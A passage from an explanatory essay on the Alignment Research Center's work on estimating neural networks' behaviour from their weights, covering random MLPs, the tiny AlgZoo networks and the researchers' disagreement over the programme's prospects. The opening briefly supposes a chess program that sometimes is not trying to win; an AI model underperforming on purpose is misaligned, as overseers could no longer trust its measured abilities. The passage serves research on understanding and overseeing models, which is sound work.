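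Such an explanation wouldn't describe in words what a model is trying to do. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says that an explanation of a chess program would never include the statement that the program isn't trying to win. But the estimated chance of winning should fall in the games where it isn't trying, because whatever makes it try is part of how it wins.

### Random networks and tiny ones

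The best result so far is for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) calculate the average output of such networks without running any inputs. They start with the known distribution of the inputs and work out, layer by layer, the means of the neurons' activity, how the neurons vary together and, for more precision, further statistics of the same kind.

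For a network of width $n$ and fixed depth, their best method takes time proportional to $n/\varepsilon^2$, compared with $n^2/\varepsilon^2$ for sampling. The proof covers only polynomial activation functions and requires a fairly small error. In experiments on more ordinary networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method beat sampling over a wide range of budgets, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. It also did better when estimating the probability of rarer events, which is encouraging for a programme concerned with catastrophes. But a random network has learned no structure, so the explanation $\pi$ can be empty, and the result does not address the harder problem of explaining learned structure.

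Trained networks, even tiny ones, are much harder to explain. Jacob Hilton's *AlgZoo* (2026), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes networks that learned to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The smallest has 10 parameters, takes lists of two numbers, and fails about once in 13,000 attempts. ARC could derive this rate from the weights with a handful of calculations, whereas estimating it by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

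Hilton counts bits of surprise to decide whether such an explanation is complete. Checking the signs and sizes of the weights contributed 14 bits, one for each yes-or-no fact that could have turned out otherwise. Comparing coefficients in four regions added 4 bits, and finding two pairs of coefficients equal to within one part in 2,048 added 22, for a total of 40. An explanation is complete if this total is no larger than the number of bits that training needed to select the network, which Hilton considers plausible here. By the same standard, an explanation that lists all the capitals could be complete, because training had to select that information too.

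The largest of these networks that ARC more or less understands has 32 parameters. The next one it studied in depth has 432 parameters, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out what five of its 16 neurons do. One, for example, tracks the largest number up to the previous step. Most of the other neurons have too many strong connections for this kind of analysis. ARC also could not use what it understood to produce an estimate of the network's accuracy that was competitive with sampling.

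### What would settle the dispute

Hilton has made that estimate an open challenge. A method has to match sampling on average over many slightly altered copies of the network, so that nobody can win with a lucky guess. One commenter on Christiano's announcement claims to have calculated the accuracy exactly from the weights, but the code is private, so others can't check the claim.

Solving the challenge for one network would be modest evidence for ARC's programme. Matolcsi says he would be extremely impressed by a method that works for several networks on different tasks, and more hopeful about realistic cases. It would count heavily against the programme if each new network required months of custom analysis, or if finding the explanation took far more work than training the network. Christiano's riskier bet is that explaining a behaviour isn't much harder than finding it by training, which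 he thinks is less likely than not.

An older ARC post, *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, gives some reason for hope. It proposes building the explanation during training. Each training step changes the network only a little, so the explanation might need only a small change too. Winer thinks that watching the training is necessary in any case. Most cryptographers believe that a finished program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly learn anything from its code beyond what it outputs. If a network's workings could be hidden in its weights this way, someone who saw only the finished network could not feasibly work them out. But Winer also admits that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to put learned structure into an estimator.

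None of these tests would settle the dispute about empirical regularities, because in all of them the researchers know exactly where the inputs come from. To settle it, ARC would have to explain a network trained on real text, and capitals would make a good first case. Researchers could give an estimator the weights of a small language model and a list of simple facts about its training text, such as which capital appears with which country and in which wordings. If the estimator could predict that the model will fail on requests ending in a colon, without running the model on such requests, ARC's division between facts and computation would have worked. Matolcsi's objection would stand if the prediction came out right only after someone added "the model doesn't answer after colons" to the list.

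Matolcsi thinks the full programme has about zero chance of succeeding. Christiano gives it about a 10% chance of succeeding before AI systems make ARC's work obsolete. He also thinks that if it is going to fail, there is a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months.
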